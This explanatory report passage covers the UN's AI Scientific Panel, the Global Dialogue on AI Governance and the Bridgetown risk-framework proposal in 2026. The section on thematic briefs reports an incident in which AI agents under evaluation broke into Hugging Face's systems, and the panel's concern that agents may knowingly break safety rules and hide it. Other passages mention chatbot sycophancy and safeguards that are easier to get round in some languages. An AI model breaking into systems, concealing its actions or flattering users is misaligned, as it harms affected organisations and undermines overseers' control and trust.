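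Some of the figures in an annual report on AI will always go out of date quickly. The panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, systems could complete tasks three to eight times as long by the next annual report. Findings that change more slowly, such as the shares of computing power or the lack of independent testing, are probably more useful to governments than the test scores.

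### The thematic briefs

The panel publishes briefs to keep up with developments in AI. The first concerned an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the panel's announcement of the brief on 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long thought could cause people to lose control of AI: the system has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and nothing around it stops it. He said that all three had occurred together in a real system.

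The panel offered two explanations of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals that nobody chose, and that agents may then knowingly break safety rules and hide what they are doing. Better security would fix the first problem but might only delay the second. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating the uncertainty about this as proof that AI will stay controllable.

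The second brief, on capacity-building, came out on 22 November. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief argues that a country can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build its own, depending on the problem and its budget. The panel found that data has the highest reuse value but attracts the least investment. A country could adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

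The brief also covers safety in languages with little training data. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, users can get round a model's protections more easily in some of these languages, and the panel recommends tests written with native speakers. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres cited this advice at a summit in Barbados the next day.

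This is practical advice for governments that will never train a frontier model. Xinhua also reports the panel's view that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks". That seems too optimistic for countries that adapt open models, because the panel warned in July that adapting such a model can weaken or remove its safeguards, and that its developer cannot then see or stop misuse.

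Briefs can be published faster than annual reports, but Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny. The panel released the first brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York.

### Independence from companies and donors

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names two of them: Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. The resolution allows this as long as no more than two members come from the same company.

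Companies build nearly all the leading models and employ many of the people who understand them, which is a good reason to include them. But a panel can draw on these people's knowledge without making them members. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended an expert committee with no direct ties to industry or government, whose working groups could each include up to three specialists with industry ties.

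The UN says members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. Each has also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but that promise does not address the conflict of interest of a member who owns shares in an AI company or hopes to keep working for one. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the Preliminary Report. They compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database, and with the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews the forms in confidence. They want the AI panel to publish full declarations and adopt rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

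The panel's funding raises similar questions. The resolution required Guterres to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions, which the donors or the UN must make public. The Preliminary Report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues object that the report doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the contributions. They stress that this is not evidence that donors have captured the panel, and suggest pooling contributions so that no donor funds a particular piece of work.

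In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding, and four days earlier the panel had published a brief that was unflattering to OpenAI. But the acknowledgement strengthens the case for publishing declarations of interest, because outsiders need the details to judge how serious a conflict is.

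### Independence from the UN

Governments also wanted to limit the role of the UN's own staff. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for donors and for responsibility over AI, and that member states did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat alone. The office still coordinates the secretariat, under Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, with staff from other agencies. Nine UN officials served as rapporteurs for the Preliminary Report, and three people from United Nations University helped draft and edit it.

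The UN replies that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the three drafters answered to the panel on matters of content. These are sensible protections, but parts of the report do favour the UN. The panel assumes that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this kind, calls a UN platform a "promising option" for talks with developers and suggests that Guterres's proposed fund for AI may help poorer countries. The members may well believe all this, but the firewall that Tucker and colleagues propose between the scientific work and the secretariat would make it easier to trust that they do.

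### Disputes over the content

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for relying on results from developers or organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers largely design their own safety tests. The criticism is fair for the section on AI and hacking, which draws heavily on what Anthropic published about its own model. It is weaker for the study of task lengths, which came from METR, an outside research group.

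They have a stronger case about disagreement. The panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists differ, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member has to endorse every point. It sets conflicting studies side by side, as in its discussion of employment, but does not show where the members themselves disagreed or how confident they were in each finding.

They complain that the panel neglects existing harms in favour of frontier AI and catastrophe, which seems overstated because much of the report deals with children, languages, discrimination and work. They also say it dwells on how inadequate governance frameworks are instead of building on instruments such as the EU's AI Act. The panel did write that most of the instruments needed already exist, but it said little about how to use them.

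Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", which mentions neither designers nor objectives. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", but the EU's AI Act of 2024 kept the idea that people design a system's autonomy. Salvaggio argues that the panel's wording makes AI seem to come from nowhere and lets companies escape blame. One of his examples is the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users, which leaves out that companies trained and released them.

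Salvaggio is right about that sentence, and a government that copied the definition into law might find it harder to say who is liable. But the rest of the report does discuss the people responsible. The panel writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, as he acknowledges, and states that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. That last point comes close to the kind of prescription the resolution rules out. Describing a model's deceptive behaviour also doesn't excuse its developer, who may be responsible for a result that nobody intended.

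The panel's first full annual report is due in May 2027. Governments cannot edit the panel's findings, but they can end its work. Later in 2027, when governments review the Global Digital Compact, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

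## The Global Dialogue and the dispute over the UN's role

The Scientific Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Resolution 79/325 also created. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting, lasting at most two days, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy. It alternates between Geneva and New York and always takes place alongside another UN conference. Like the panel, it covers only civilian AI.

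The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session of the Global Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary in their own name. Delegates do not negotiate the summary or vote on it, so a government can take part without agreeing to anything. At UNESCO in 2021, by contrast, delegates argued over single words because their governments were going to adopt the Recommendation.

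According to the UN, the organisers grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes for the first session. The themes were the opportunities and effects of AI; the gap between countries in skills, computing power and access to open-source software; safety and the compatibility of national rules; and human rights, transparency and human oversight.

### The first session in Geneva

The co-chairs for 2026 were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Their six-month consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

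The organizations that sent written comments wanted very different things from the meeting. The Global South Alliance (2026), a coalition of civil society groups, asked for agreed "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that are unacceptable because of the risk to human rights, democracy or society. CCIA (2026), a US technology trade association, asked that industry take part "on equal footing with governments".

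Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The difference may be smaller than it seems. The OECD's reply (2026) shows that the consultation form let respondents choose up to four themes for urgent action, so a government could choose both capacity-building and safety. A ministry with no engineers or computing power also cannot test a model, so it may reasonably see capacity as the first step towards safety.

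The session took place on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to the Co-Chairs' Summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 people and more than 170 countries. Two other UN technology events were starting in Geneva the same week, which may explain some of the difference.

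Tammsaar told the opening plenary that the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Setting the Scene*. Guterres went further, asking for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating its risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that a child can reach, stop their models from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person who can help. He wanted AI companies to publish their carbon emissions, water use and land use, and to run every data centre on renewable power by 2030. He said more than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN network on capacity-building.

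Delegates then heard the panel's preliminary findings, discussed each theme in turn and finished with a plenary for ministers and other participants. The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI can do a lot for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks, and if countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
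- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and the protection of children in particular.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

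Few governments would object to these four points, which follow governments' priorities more closely than anyone else's. The first two are about development and capacity, and none deals specifically with testing or controlling frontier models. The points also omit the red lines that the Global South Alliance had asked for. The passage on children comes closest to something Guterres had requested, but it leaves out his three rules for companies.

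### What the main governments and blocs want

The United States let Resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025 without asking for a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the UN's press summary. It was much blunter about AI four weeks later, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told a UN debate that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (Axios, 2025). The UN formally launched the Dialogue in New York the next day, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

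In a written statement to a UN committee that year, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". This was a change of policy, since the Biden administration had sponsored the General Assembly's first general resolution on AI in March 2024. Kratsios repeated the new position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying AI could not bring a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

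The United States sent officials to Geneva, although some accounts describe it as absent. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. The month before, a State Department official had said there was value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration prefers to work with governments it chooses. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of growth-oriented AI policy at a summit of Pax Silica, the administration's partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals.

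China supports the UN's role and is also building its own organisation. In its action plan on global AI governance, published in July 2025, China named the UN as the main channel and backed both the panel and the Dialogue. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai that Guterres attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

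Tanner and colleagues see the organisation as part of an alternative structure for governing AI. It could also complement the UN, which has little money for the training and computing power that developing countries want. Either way, China will have more influence in a 29-member body that it founded than in a 193-member forum.

The European Union wants the UN to provide shared evidence. In Geneva, it asked for "a credible, independent scientific baseline" and warned against a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical progress regardless of the consequences. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the bloc had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to more than governments. The EU has its own binding AI law, so it can ask the UN for evidence more than rules.

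The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, puts participation and practical help first. In August 2025 Iraq, speaking for the group and China, called for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" and listed sovereignty, equity and transparency as principles. It said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had not given up its core demands for capacity-building and a meaningful part in decisions.

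Many countries are working with more than one side. El Salvador joined Pax Silica shortly before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. The EU, Chile and Kazakhstan joined at the same time, and Kazakhstan's president was in Shanghai three weeks later.

### Whether AI rules need every country

The case for the UN starts with most countries using AI that they did not build and have little say over. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes their choice as between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) argues that the UN must lead because governance is otherwise fragmented. Guterres similarly said in Geneva that a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and "protects no one".

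According to an automatic UN transcript, a speaker in Geneva said that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which tests count and which languages those tests cover. A model could therefore pass every respected safety test and still be unsafe in a language the tests don't cover. Governments outside the main forums would have no easy way to get the tests changed.

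Guterres has overstated how new AI discussions are to many countries. In November he said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica. That would leave only 52 with earlier experience, but 102 states had joined the first UNESCO session in 2021. The figure makes more sense if he meant forums outside the UN, since the Advisory Body had found that 118 countries were missing from those.

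Opponents point out that countries disagree about privacy, surveillance and what people may say, and that their AI laws reflect this. A common rule against AI-made falsehoods, for example, would need a common definition of a falsehood, which the United States, China and Russia are unlikely to agree on. The Trump administration also worries that its rivals would shape any global standard. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained of burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese influence over standards for facial recognition. The White House instead offers its allies "real AI sovereignty" (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In practice this means buying American technology, a dependence that worries some of the UN's supporters.

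There is good evidence for some of these concerns. Russia and Iran did try to weaken the human rights language at UNESCO. The UN is also slow, and three years passed between Guterres's first favourable remark about an AI agency and the first session of a forum with no powers. But without powers the forum cannot exercise "centralized control", so Kratsios's objection applies much better to what the Dialogue might become than to its present form.

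Aneja and Gupta have nearly the opposite complaint. They point out that many of the harms discussed in Geneva were already well documented, and that the UN lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They also found that military AI and domestic surveillance were largely missing. Although only military AI is outside the Dialogue's remit, the organisers depend on the goodwill of 163 delegations and have little reason to press governments that practise surveillance.

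The value of universal membership depends on the problem. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, so if the danger is that developers lose control of a frontier model, signatures from the other 191 UN members would add much less. But that agreement might not help at all if models fail in Tigrinya, or if a small country cannot hold a foreign company responsible for an accident.

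A middle position is to make rules compatible without making them identical. "Interoperability" is one of the seven subjects in the resolution. Countries could agree on how to test whether a model helps people break into computers and how to report the result. A developer would run the test once, and each government would decide what score was too high. Countries could also agree on a common format for reporting accidents, while leaving rules on speech entirely to national law.

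This seems the most promising basis for agreement, because it fits both the EU's request for shared evidence and the State Department's interest in real-world harms. Agreement would still be difficult, because the US and China would each presumably like the common method to be their own. The US government has its own agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In Geneva, the day after the Dialogue, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and evaluation resources.

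### Bridgetown and the proposed risk framework

At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 national leaders raised AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The same month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower development of AI. Meanwhile, Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

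On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 participants from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. Guterres used it to call on member states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight. He listed six elements:

- safety measures that all countries share
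- common ways of testing AI systems
- clear standards and safeguards
- a minimum level of transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that cannot carry out the rest by themselves

Most of this is compatible with the middle position. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Guterres said that there is no single model for dealing with AI risk, and that countries should use comparable assessments and common terms and learn from serious accidents. Independent oversight is the exception. Guterres did not say who would do it or whether a developer could refuse. If the overseers could demand access to an AI model, the proposal would face the same problems of consent as an agency modelled on the IAEA.

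It is also unclear how much he expected within the year. In one statement he asked governments to develop the framework in that time, but in another the same day he called on them only to "begin discussions". The second request was much more realistic, because governments had taken eleven months after the Compact to agree on the terms of a panel and a forum.

The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants suggested regional pools of AI chips to give each country a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

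The next day Guterres took the proposal to the Security Council, during a debate on resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told governments to use the Dialogue and the panel to build cooperation, and said that AI companies should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. He could also discuss military AI there, and he warned against connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons and again called for a treaty on weapons that select and kill people without human control.

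Support came mainly from governments that already wanted stronger rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". President Macron of France said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling their products. Both ideas rely on the power of buyers, so neither requires American or Chinese consent. But Barbados is a very small market, so Mottley's condition would influence companies only if many countries imposed it together.

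Neither the United States nor China is known to have endorsed the framework by early December. The AFP report in The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two compete for the lead in AI.

### What happens in 2027

The second session of the Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In October the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than López and Tammsaar's was, because the resolution requires them to consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This will be the first time that governments have to agree on anything of substance through the Dialogue, and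 it is the obvious place to start on Guterres's framework.

Those understandings will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues write that the May session coincides with the review, but the resolution schedules the review for the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue continues. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but makes arrangements only for 2026 and 2027, so no third session has a date or a host.

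Guterres is due to leave office before any of this happens. The Security Council must recommend a successor for the General Assembly to appoint. By 19 November the Council had held eight secret ballots without a result, and officials were considering an acting chief or an extension of his term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that there was still no agreement on 4 December. Speaking in Qatar the next day, Guterres blamed divisions between the major powers and called the Council "paralysed", according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026). He has said he will advise his successor that people must control AI properly to keep control of their world, but the next Secretary-General will be free to drop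 the framework.
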